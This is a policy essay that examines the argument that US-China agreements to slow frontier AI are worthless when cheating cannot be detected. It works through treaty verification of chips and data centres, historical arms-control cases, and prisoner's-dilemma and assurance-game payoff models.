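# The argument that AI restraint agreements are worthless if cheating cannot be caught

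## The claim, who makes it, and the premises it needs

A restraint agreement is a deal between governments to slow or temporarily stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems and their successors. Some researchers, politicians and AI company employees want such a deal, mostly because they fear that developers will lose control of what they build. To do much good, it would have to bind both the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. A common objection is that a rival government would sign, continue in secret and overtake whoever complied, so an agreement whose violations nobody can catch is worthless to the state that honours it.

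Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an August 2026 commentary against an open letter by AI company staff, states this view bluntly. It asks how any committee could inspect Chinese progress, arguing that AI development gives off no gas that a satellite could detect and that no inspector could vouch for companies under an authoritarian government in a country of that size. It concludes that an agreement with China would be "unverifiable by its nature" and that in practice it "slows down exactly one country: ours".

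Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar verdict two years earlier by a different argument. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy. In arms control, breakout means that a state quickly leaves or breaks an agreement so that it can win before the others can respond. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research at some point and to improve so fast that a lead of only months could decide the military balance. Each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was tempted too.

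Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote why he thinks nuclear arms control worked better. When Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by one would not have removed the other's deterrent. In a world with no warheads, the first state to build a few would dominate. He likens AI to the world without warheads, because a treaty-breaker "could gain a huge edge by secretly starting a crash program". He limits this claim to a tight race and to the early phase around superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would have Washington offer China a deal, and he expects Beijing to accept because it would have no better option.

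Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* relies on the record of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired them since. The essay credits American security guarantees, much more than the treaty, with holding other countries back, and it ends by saying that unilateral disarmament does not work. The nuclear record is weaker evidence about cheating than it looks, because India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT and so broke no promise under it. Of the four, only North Korea joined, pursued a weapon as a member and then withdrew, and inspectors had found discrepancies in its declarations about a decade before it left.

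Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official responsible for AI, used the same phrase at a public event on September 23, 2026, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk reported. He did not mention cheating. He was responding to calls for a slowdown in general. Some of those would bind only American companies, and "unilateral" is a fair word for them, but applying it to an agreement between two states assumes that the other state will break the agreement.

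### What an agreement would restrain

Developers train a frontier model by running enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, using specialised chips to do the arithmetic. The computing capacity of a group of chips is the number of operations it can perform per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. For example, Aschenbrenner estimated in Situational Awareness that the H100 had perhaps three times the performance of its predecessor, the A100, and that Huawei's Ascend 910B was roughly level with the A100. By those estimates, 30,000 of the Huawei chips amount to about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

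Limits on chips appeal to treaty drafters because inspectors can count chips. But a state that held its chip numbers steady could still advance through better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits with at least half of AI progress.

Three kinds of restraint come up in the debate:

- A pause stops frontier work, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met.
- A cap sets a ceiling, for instance on the size of a training run or on a country's computing capacity, and lets work continue beneath it.
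- Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for this.

The choice between a pause, a cap and a pacing deal affects what counts as cheating. Any large training run violates a pause, so inspectors only have to find it. Under a cap, they also have to measure it. Pacing is the most awkward case because nobody can say whether a laboratory has gone too fast until the parties agree on a measure of speed. The complaint in Dossier about "vague, subjective terms" is a strong objection to a pacing deal that leaves the pace undefined, but a much weaker one if the deal sets a number, such as a limit on yearly growth in H100-equivalents.

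### The proposals on the table

The Dossier commentary responds to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the commentary, more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; the later Free Beacon essay puts the number in the thousands. In a passage quoted in that essay, the signatories ask Washington to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They want these tools built first and do not ask the United States to sign anything on trust, so a critic who says the tools do not currently exist agrees with them on that point.

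The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Sanders introduced on September 23, would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk. Sanders has a second bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. An act of Congress cannot bind Chinese laboratories, so either bill alone would restrain only the United States, apart from whatever the export ban denied to others. Sanders has also called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international pause and a ban on superintelligence. The charge of unilateral disarmament applies more to the bills than to the treaty he wants.

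The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has warned for two decades about losing control of AI, drafted a detailed treaty in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a fixed size. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which is very small by industry standards, would have to move it into declared, monitored facilities. Much of the text covers verification, or how parties check that others keep their promises.

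Most serious proposals for an international deal are mutual and include verification. Opponents often conflate the claim that an unverified deal is worthless with the claim that no AI deal can be verified. A supporter of the MIRI draft can accept the first claim, which may well be why the draft includes inspections. Only the second claim counts against the draft, and evidence about data centres, chips and intelligence services could refute it. The Dossier writer asserts this second claim in two sentences about satellites and inspectors, and draws everything else from it.

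The first claim is not self-evident either. A promise that nobody can check may still hold if breaking it brings little gain, or if the other side has its own reasons to keep it. There is also a wide range of possibilities between certain detection and none, in which a cheater runs some risk of exposure each year and has to decide whether the gain is worth that risk.

### Where US-China talks stand

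The United States and China have not agreed to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions, according to MeriTalk. But Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue while the president rejected guardrails in public.

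*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the summit produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify. The White House published both items late on September 25. China's State Council confirmed them the next day in nearly the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" ("super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) gives both versions.

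Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, described part of the plan in a speech on November 10. The governments expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) summarized the plan as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development". A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

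Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi spoke of cooperating to keep AI "under human control". VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two powers therefore have an unverified promise about AI, but it concerns military use, and a state that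 broke it would not get ahead in developing frontier models.

On November 20 Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a new position for him, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Meanwhile, the US was tightening its controls on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The rule is also a form of restraint, but Washington imposes it on China and doesn't need China's agreement.

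Later steps have changed little. On December 3, administration officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those controls concern how models behave and do not limit how fast the companies build new ones.

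Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies from the United States this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a broader agreement, a G20 compact whose principles include independent verification of AI development, as The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He hopes to conclude it in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese assent, and he will probably avoid substantive moves at this month's summit in Miami, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Trump and Xi may meet again there. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau and colleagues judge it unclear what they will do about AI.

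As of early December 2026, then, critics and supporters are arguing about a US-China agreement that neither government has put on paper.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the objection needs five premises.

1. Violations would go undetected. A state could run a forbidden programme without the other party learning of it, or at least without the other learning in time to respond.
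2. Secret cheating pays. A state that cheats while the other complies does better by its own lights than it would if both complied, even after allowing for the chance of exposure.
3. The rival would choose it. The government in question really has those preferences and is able to act on them.
4. Secret work would get far enough to matter. A programme that has to hide would still make enough progress to threaten the other side's position.
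5. The honest party, meaning the state that keeps the agreement, ends up worse off than it would have been with no deal.

From these it follows that the honest party should not have signed.

Premises 2 and 3 are distinct. An analyst can work out that cheating would benefit a state with certain aims, but the state's actual leaders may have other aims, or may fear the technology more than they fear the rival. Premise 5 requires that an honest party do worse under a deal its rival cheats on than it would in a race with no deal. Showing that it does worse than it would if everybody complied is not enough, because without a deal the rival would be racing openly and at full speed, and both countries would carry whatever risk of losing control a race brings.

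The argument needs all five premises to be true. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A defender of the argument can reply that a one-in-three chance of permanent defeat is enough reason to refuse an agreement. That is a respectable position, but it treats the agreement as a risk to be weighed against the risk of racing, which is a weaker claim than that the agreement is worthless.

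None of the four speakers argues for all five premises.

| Premise | Dossier | Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | Free Beacon | Stanley, in MeriTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undetected | Stated | Assumed in a footnote | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| 2. Pays | Unsaid | Stated | Unsaid | Unsaid |
| 3. Rival chooses it | Hinted at | Stated | Argued from the nuclear record | Unsaid |
| 4. Gets far enough | Unsaid | Stated, if months of lead decide | Unsaid | Unsaid |
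| 5. Worse than no deal | Stated | Implied | Stated as a slogan | Implied by a slogan |

Dossier hints at China's intentions in two ways. It observes that fear of AI has not spread in China as it has in America, which would be a reason to expect less commitment there. It also draws a comparison with the Paris climate agreement, under which, it says, the United States promised immediate cuts while China promised only to let its emissions peak around 2030. If that account is fair, China openly negotiated terms that favored it and would have had no need to cheat on them. The remedy for an American negotiator would be to refuse such terms.

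Premise 4 gets the least attention. Aschenbrenner comes closest to defending it, but even he mainly assumes that a very small lead would be decisive. He says China could compete in two ways, by building more data centres and power stations than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. He thinks the largest training clusters may need 100 gigawatts of electricity. Construction on that scale would be very hard to carry out in secret, so on his account a hidden programme would presumably rely on theft, which is easier to hide.

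Aschenbrenner's version also depends less on premise 1 than the others do, because a state attempting breakout can succeed even if it is discovered, provided the discovery comes too late. He predicts a sprint lasting months near the point of superintelligence, while the Dossier predicts quiet non-compliance over years. Inspectors who could reliably uncover a large secret data centre within a year would answer the Dossier's argument, but not Aschenbrenner's if the sprint took four months.

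## What it means for cheating to be undetectable

A critic who calls an AI agreement unverifiable may have any of four failures in mind, and they need different remedies.

The violation may leave no trace that an outsider could detect. Dossier refers to this when it says that AI development gives off no gas for a satellite to find. This is a claim about buildings and equipment, so it can be tested against facts about them.

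A violation may also leave traces that convince an intelligence service but that the service cannot show to anyone else. A 1985 book by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explained that verification draws on sensitive military intelligence, so most people can never judge the evidence. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, gives American examples. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many friendly governments concluded that Washington had muddled its evidence. The Clinton administration failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was connected to weapons. Doubters are sometimes right, but Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in punishing a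 violator. In a deal between only two powers, failing to convince others does less damage, because a government that is privately sure of a violation can resume its own AI work without persuading any allies.

Discovery may also come too late. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a system which finds a forbidden training run only after the cheater has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors who find a missile late can still count it and demand its destruction. But a trained model is a file, so closing the data centre that produced it does not remove the copies.

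Finally, the other side may learn of the violation in time to respond and still do nothing. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote about this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain more than he lost. Roberts thought that Iraq and North Korea supported this view, since nearly a decade of pressure had failed to bring either back into compliance. North Korea is the better example, because Iraq's accusers had been too confident. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years before. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines Iklé's question through these two cases and two older ones, German breaches of the Versailles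 treaty and a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which other governments also knew about.

Better sensors would not fix a failure to act on detected cheating. A critic who expects such a failure has moved from premise 1 to premise 2, because he is now arguing about how much exposure would hurt the cheater.

### Hidden cheating and breakout

A state that cheats in secret wants the agreement to last, since its advantage comes from the other side's continued restraint. Exposure would end that advantage, so inspectors are a greater threat to secret cheating than to breakout, which can succeed even after it is exposed.

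Inspectors can still help by showing when cheating starts. A government that wants to use monitored chips for forbidden work has to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them alerts other states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that other states could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. After that, though, the inspectors can do little more. The outcome depends on how much the government can do with the chips it already holds before its rival responds.

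A deal can therefore be dangerous even if it is well inspected. *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, has the United States and China regulate AI jointly. Both countries can keep adding chips to monitored data centres, but the deal restricts the research they do there. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the result "dry tinder", because either government could quickly redirect those chips if the deal broke down. AI Futures Project concedes that limiting the chips themselves would meet this objection and be easier to enforce.

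Recent agreements have tended to end in the open. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors could not have stopped Russia from openly suspending its part in New START in 2023, before the treaty expired in 2026, or the United States from withdrawing from the Iran deal after about two years.

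### The chance of discovery over time

Suppose that a hidden programme has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each month, independent of the other months. Its chance of staying hidden for *n* months is then 0.95 to the power *n*. The chance of discovery is 46 per cent within a year and 71 per cent within two years, but only 19 per cent for a programme that finishes in four months.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the assumption that each month's risk is independent is doubtful. A site that escapes notice in March because it lies under a mountain will escape in April for the same reason. Suppose the cheater has an even chance of having hidden its site perfectly, and otherwise runs a 10 per cent risk of discovery each month. The overall risk in the first month is still 5 per cent, but the chance of discovery is 36 per cent after one year and 46 per cent after two, and it never passes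 50 per cent however long the programme runs. An honest party that treated each month's 5 per cent risk as independent would feel much safer than it should.

The risk of detection also changes over a programme's life. Buying chips and constructing a building attract attention that a finished site may not. But as the staff grows, there are more people who might talk, and a single tip can direct satellites and informants to one place.

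A careful cheater would also start early. The AI Futures Project estimates how much computing capacity China could divert if it began a year before the deal, when nobody had started counting. According to a reader who quotes the estimate in the discussion of the group's post, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 per cent confidence interval) without Washington getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Washington might strongly suspect a violation well before it had evidence that clear.

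### What outsiders can see

The monthly risk depends heavily on what the agreement limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by how much they need from the suspected state. Some need little or no access, some need its permission, and some need special rules about hardware.

Large data centres are the easiest things to check without permission. They use a great deal of power, and their cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Dossier is right that there is no gas to detect, but inspectors can look for cooling towers instead. Detection is getting harder, however. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work at Google DeepMind that makes spreading one training run over several distant sites about a hundred times more bandwidth-efficient, which reduces the need for a single giant building.

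Satellites can't see chips, but only a few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors at those companies could count new chips as they are produced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC, China's own chipmaker, and Beijing would have to grant it.

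Training runs are harder to detect. Aditya Sinha, a public policy writer, notes in The New Indian Express that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The network traffic that distinguishes the two stays inside the building, so verifying a limit on training requires people or instruments on the premises.

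Algorithmic research is even harder to detect, since much of it consists of ideas, code and small experiments. Daley points out that it can also get around a limit on training runs without anyone cheating.

The rate at which AI systems improve their successors may be the hardest thing to verify. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on it, modeled on the Cold War SALT agreements. Sinha objects that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, while nobody has built a way to measure the speed of self-improvement. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think that inspectors inside the companies could restrain self-improvement without measuring its speed. The inspectors would audit the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents may work on their own. This would work only if the inspectors were let in.

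### How small a site can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to establish how small a site can be before searchers can no longer find it. They sorted the policies in eight proposals for controlling AI under three tasks: stopping misuse of the chips that inspectors already monitor, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that a state has hidden. They then asked whether each task stays feasible as the forbidden site gets smaller. They relied on published data about chips, buildings and cooling equipment, made no measurements of their own, and set aside legal and political obstacles.

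They judge that the first two tasks remain feasible at much smaller sizes, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. The search for hidden chips breaks down first. Their analysis shows why:

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
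| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. They base this threshold largely on one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, though there were only four. They acknowledge that this doesn't set a lower limit on the size of site that could be found with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

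A state that wants to hide a site has more options, such as generating its own electricity, cutting the site off from outside networks, or building underground and damping the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say concealment is under-investigated and the uncertainty is large. Their conclusion does not mean that such a site would probably escape notice, and it includes no monthly odds of detection.

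Sales records put a rough ceiling on the total. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming a company, and about 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not reveal where it is, however, and Epoch's catalogue of large sites covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

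Astral Codex Ten cites a much more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This conflicts with Epoch's figure less than it seems to, because Epoch counted what outsiders have managed to find using public sources, while the AI Futures Project is predicting what governments could find with the manufacturers' customer records.

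If the parties also controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to find hidden chips only once, at the start, because the hidden stock could not grow. MIRI's draft treaty needs something like this. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, so nobody could enforce it by searching satellite images for buildings.

### Whether a state could fake what its chips are doing

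Inspectors may know where the chips are without knowing what they are doing. Choussat and Khoja report the sceptics' argument that governments would accept monitoring devices only if the devices kept trade secrets safe, and that such devices are not yet robust. A determined state could extract the secret keys from its chips, or even flip bits with a laser, to report an innocent workload in place of a forbidden one. On this view, a slowdown would have to wait for years of research.

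They reply that people can do the checking. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the hardware and permission to read code, messages and work logs. To catch projects outside those companies, auditors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing capacity each side had declared. Satellite pictures and electricity use would serve as a further check.

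The reply is strongest for coarse limits. If an agreement caps the number of chips in a country, it doesn't matter what the chips are running. If it requires a data centre to shut down, there is no workload to fake, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. Faking a workload matters when an agreement lets the chips run but forbids some uses of them.

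*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes the opposite view from Choussat and Khoja. It argues that checking only totals, such as the computation that went into a model or the share of capacity spent on training, is not enough to guard against covert development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual workloads. This seems right for a pacing deal with detailed rules. Baker and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect that states could evade the technical devices until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation. But they say it is unclear how well those human methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

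Whole-lab inspection is also hard for governments to accept. Choussat and Khoja argue that opening the laboratories would give away little, since foreign spies can already steal most of what is in them. A security official might agree about the spies and still refuse to let inspectors in. Daley thinks this problem reinforces itself, because fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand still more access.

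### Which agreements the premise fits

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced the same problem in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not seismologists' figures. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

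An AI agreement could follow the same rule. Premise 1 is weak when applied to a cap on large data centres or on the production of new chips, provided that inspectors can enter the chip factories. A cheater might still hide a stock of older chips, perhaps tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, and the danger would depend on what that many chips could accomplish. The premise is much stronger when applied to a limit on algorithmic research or on the rate of self-improvement, because outsiders can observe almost nothing without access to the laboratories. A low ceiling like MIRI's is enforceable only to the extent that the chip records are complete. In the short sprint that Aschenbrenner expects, even a cap on large data centres would be hard to enforce unless inspectors are already inside when the work begins.

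## When secret cheating pays: the assumed payoffs

Suppose that no satellite, inspector or informant could ever reveal a violation. A rival would still have no reason to cheat unless cheating left it better off than complying, which is what premise 2 asserts. Game theorists check such a claim by ranking what a state gets from each combination of choices. Under an agreement between two states, each can comply or race in secret, so there are four payoffs:

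- T, the temptation payoff, goes to a state that cheats while the other complies.
- R, the reward, goes to each state when both comply.
- P, the punishment, goes to each state when both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that complies while the other cheats.

The order of the four determines which game the states are playing.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best choice if the other complies | Best choice if the other races |
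|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Cheat | Race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Comply | Race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Cheat | Comply |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Cheat | Race |

People who make this objection to AI agreements usually argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a state that is sure of its partner wants to comply. Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In deadlock both states would rather race than hold back together, so they have nothing to negotiate.

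Penalties and retaliation can sustain cooperation when states deal with each other repeatedly, but neither works against a violation that nobody detects. If cheating is undetectable, a state has reason to comply only when it does better by complying than by cheating.

### A prize and a shared catastrophe

A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a model simple enough to work through by hand. Mutual restraint is worth 0 to both sides. The first side to build superintelligence wins permanently, because its system can defeat or prevent any later one. The winner loses control of the system with probability *c*, and both sides then lose *L* in the resulting catastrophe. Otherwise the winner gains *V* and the other side loses *V*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

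The four payoffs follow:

- T = (1 − c)V − cL
- R = 0
- P = −cL
- S = −(1 − c)V − cL

*V* drops out of P because each racer is as likely to lose it as to gain it. A racer gains by cheating on a partner that complies only if T is greater than R, which requires (1 − c)V to exceed cL, or *c* to be below V/(V + L). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a racer gains by cheating whenever the risk is under 50 per cent. The risk has to be under 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and under 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

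Take *V* as 10 and *L* as 90, so that the threshold is 10 per cent, and compare a risk below it with a risk above it:

| Payoff | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T, cheating alone | 5 | −10 |
| R, mutual restraint | 0 | 0 |
| P, mutual racing | −4.5 | −18 |
| S, being cheated | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and premise 2 is true. At 20 per cent, they are ordered as in an assurance game, so a state that knew its partner was complying would do worse by cheating than by complying, even with no chance of being caught.

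The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. A state deciding whether to cheat on a partner it trusts to comply is choosing between mutual restraint and racing alone, where it cannot lose. This matters because hawks argue mainly from how bad losing would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the hawk Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button". His fear is a good reason not to be the only state that complies, but it doesn't give a state any reason to cheat on a partner who is complying.

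Fear of being cheated can still wreck an agreement in an assurance game. In the 20 per cent column, a state that expects its partner to cheat will race, because racing yields −18 and complying yields −26. It should comply only if it thinks the probability that its partner is complying is at least (1 − c)V/cL, which is 44 per cent with these numbers. The required probability falls to 11 per cent if the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent, but rises to 90 per cent if the risk is 11 per cent, barely above the threshold. Being unable to detect cheating therefore does damage even where cheating brings no gain, because neither side can reassure the other.

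Some of the model's simplifications matter less than they seem to. For example, it ignores the chance that a secret programme never produces superintelligence. But a failed programme brings no gain and causes no catastrophe, so a lower chance of success reduces the expected gain and the risk in the same proportion. The threshold therefore stays the same, leaving aside the cost of running the programme.

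### Deadlock and chicken

The model also assumes that restraint sacrifices nothing, although an agreement might delay new medicines or economic growth. Suppose that a race that ends safely also gives both sides a benefit of 5, whoever wins. With *V* and *L* as before, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint when the risk of catastrophe is below 5.3 per cent, so the game is a deadlock and neither side wants an agreement. Between 5.3 and 14.3 per cent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above that it is an assurance game. The benefit therefore raises the risk at which cheating stops being worthwhile from 10 per cent to 14.3 per cent.

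The size of that benefit depends on the agreement. Under a cap, the parties can keep using existing systems, so they give up only what more advanced systems would have added. A temporary pause only delays those gains. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes other conditions that can lead to deadlock. It can arise when risk is low if losing is less bad than winning is good, or for just one side if that side expects to win.

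The model also assumes that a race is equally dangerous whether one state races or both do. Two racers may well be more dangerous, because each would be tempted to skimp on safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two. Each side now loses 18 if both race, while a side that complies and is cheated loses 14. The game becomes chicken, and the honest side's best response on discovering a violation is to go on complying. A cheater who understood this would have little reason to fear being caught. Iklé worried that governments would lack the will to respond to a violation, but in this case even a resolute government would do worse by responding.

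If the risk rises to 15 per cent when one side races and 30 per cent when both do, a side that cheats alone loses 5. A side that complies while the other cheats loses 22, but it would lose 27 if it raced too. Complying is therefore best whatever the other side does, which game theorists call harmony. In the discussion below the post, its author notes that harmony becomes more likely if the losing side's AI can also cause the catastrophe.

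### Whose estimates count

Nobody knows *c*, *V* or *L*, so each government will act on its own guesses. Suppose Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5 per cent, and both assign the same values to winning and to catastrophe. Washington is then in an assurance game and Beijing in a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing would cheat, and Washington would not sign without inspections if it understood Beijing's beliefs. If the estimates were swapped, Washington would be the likely cheater. An American official who says that fears of losing control are overblown and that AI supremacy will decide the century is expressing beliefs that would give a government a strong incentive to cheat.

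The post argues that Western laboratory heads take the danger seriously enough for the assurance game to apply. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is "not zero". These statements are weak evidence about an agreement between states, because company heads would not decide whether to break it. "Not zero" is also compatible with a prisoner's dilemma, unless the speaker thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than victory would be good. Nor do the statements show whether Beijing believes a catastrophe is possible.

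The size of the prize depends just as much on who is judging it. One reader of the post objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension. The reader expected them to start around when they start taking extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If the reader is right, decision-makers will raise their estimates of *V* and *L* together, and growing alarm about AI will help an agreement less than its supporters hope.

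### What the published models assume

Formal models of the race differ on which game it is, mostly because they assume different payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying. When those risks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. That second case looks much more like an assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma of the report's title.

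Two assumptions in the RAND model limit how well it applies to secret cheating. The model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks), so neither can choose to stop. It therefore fits a pacing deal better than a pause. It also assumes that both countries share the same view of the benefits and risks, which rules out the mismatch between Washington and Beijing described above. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

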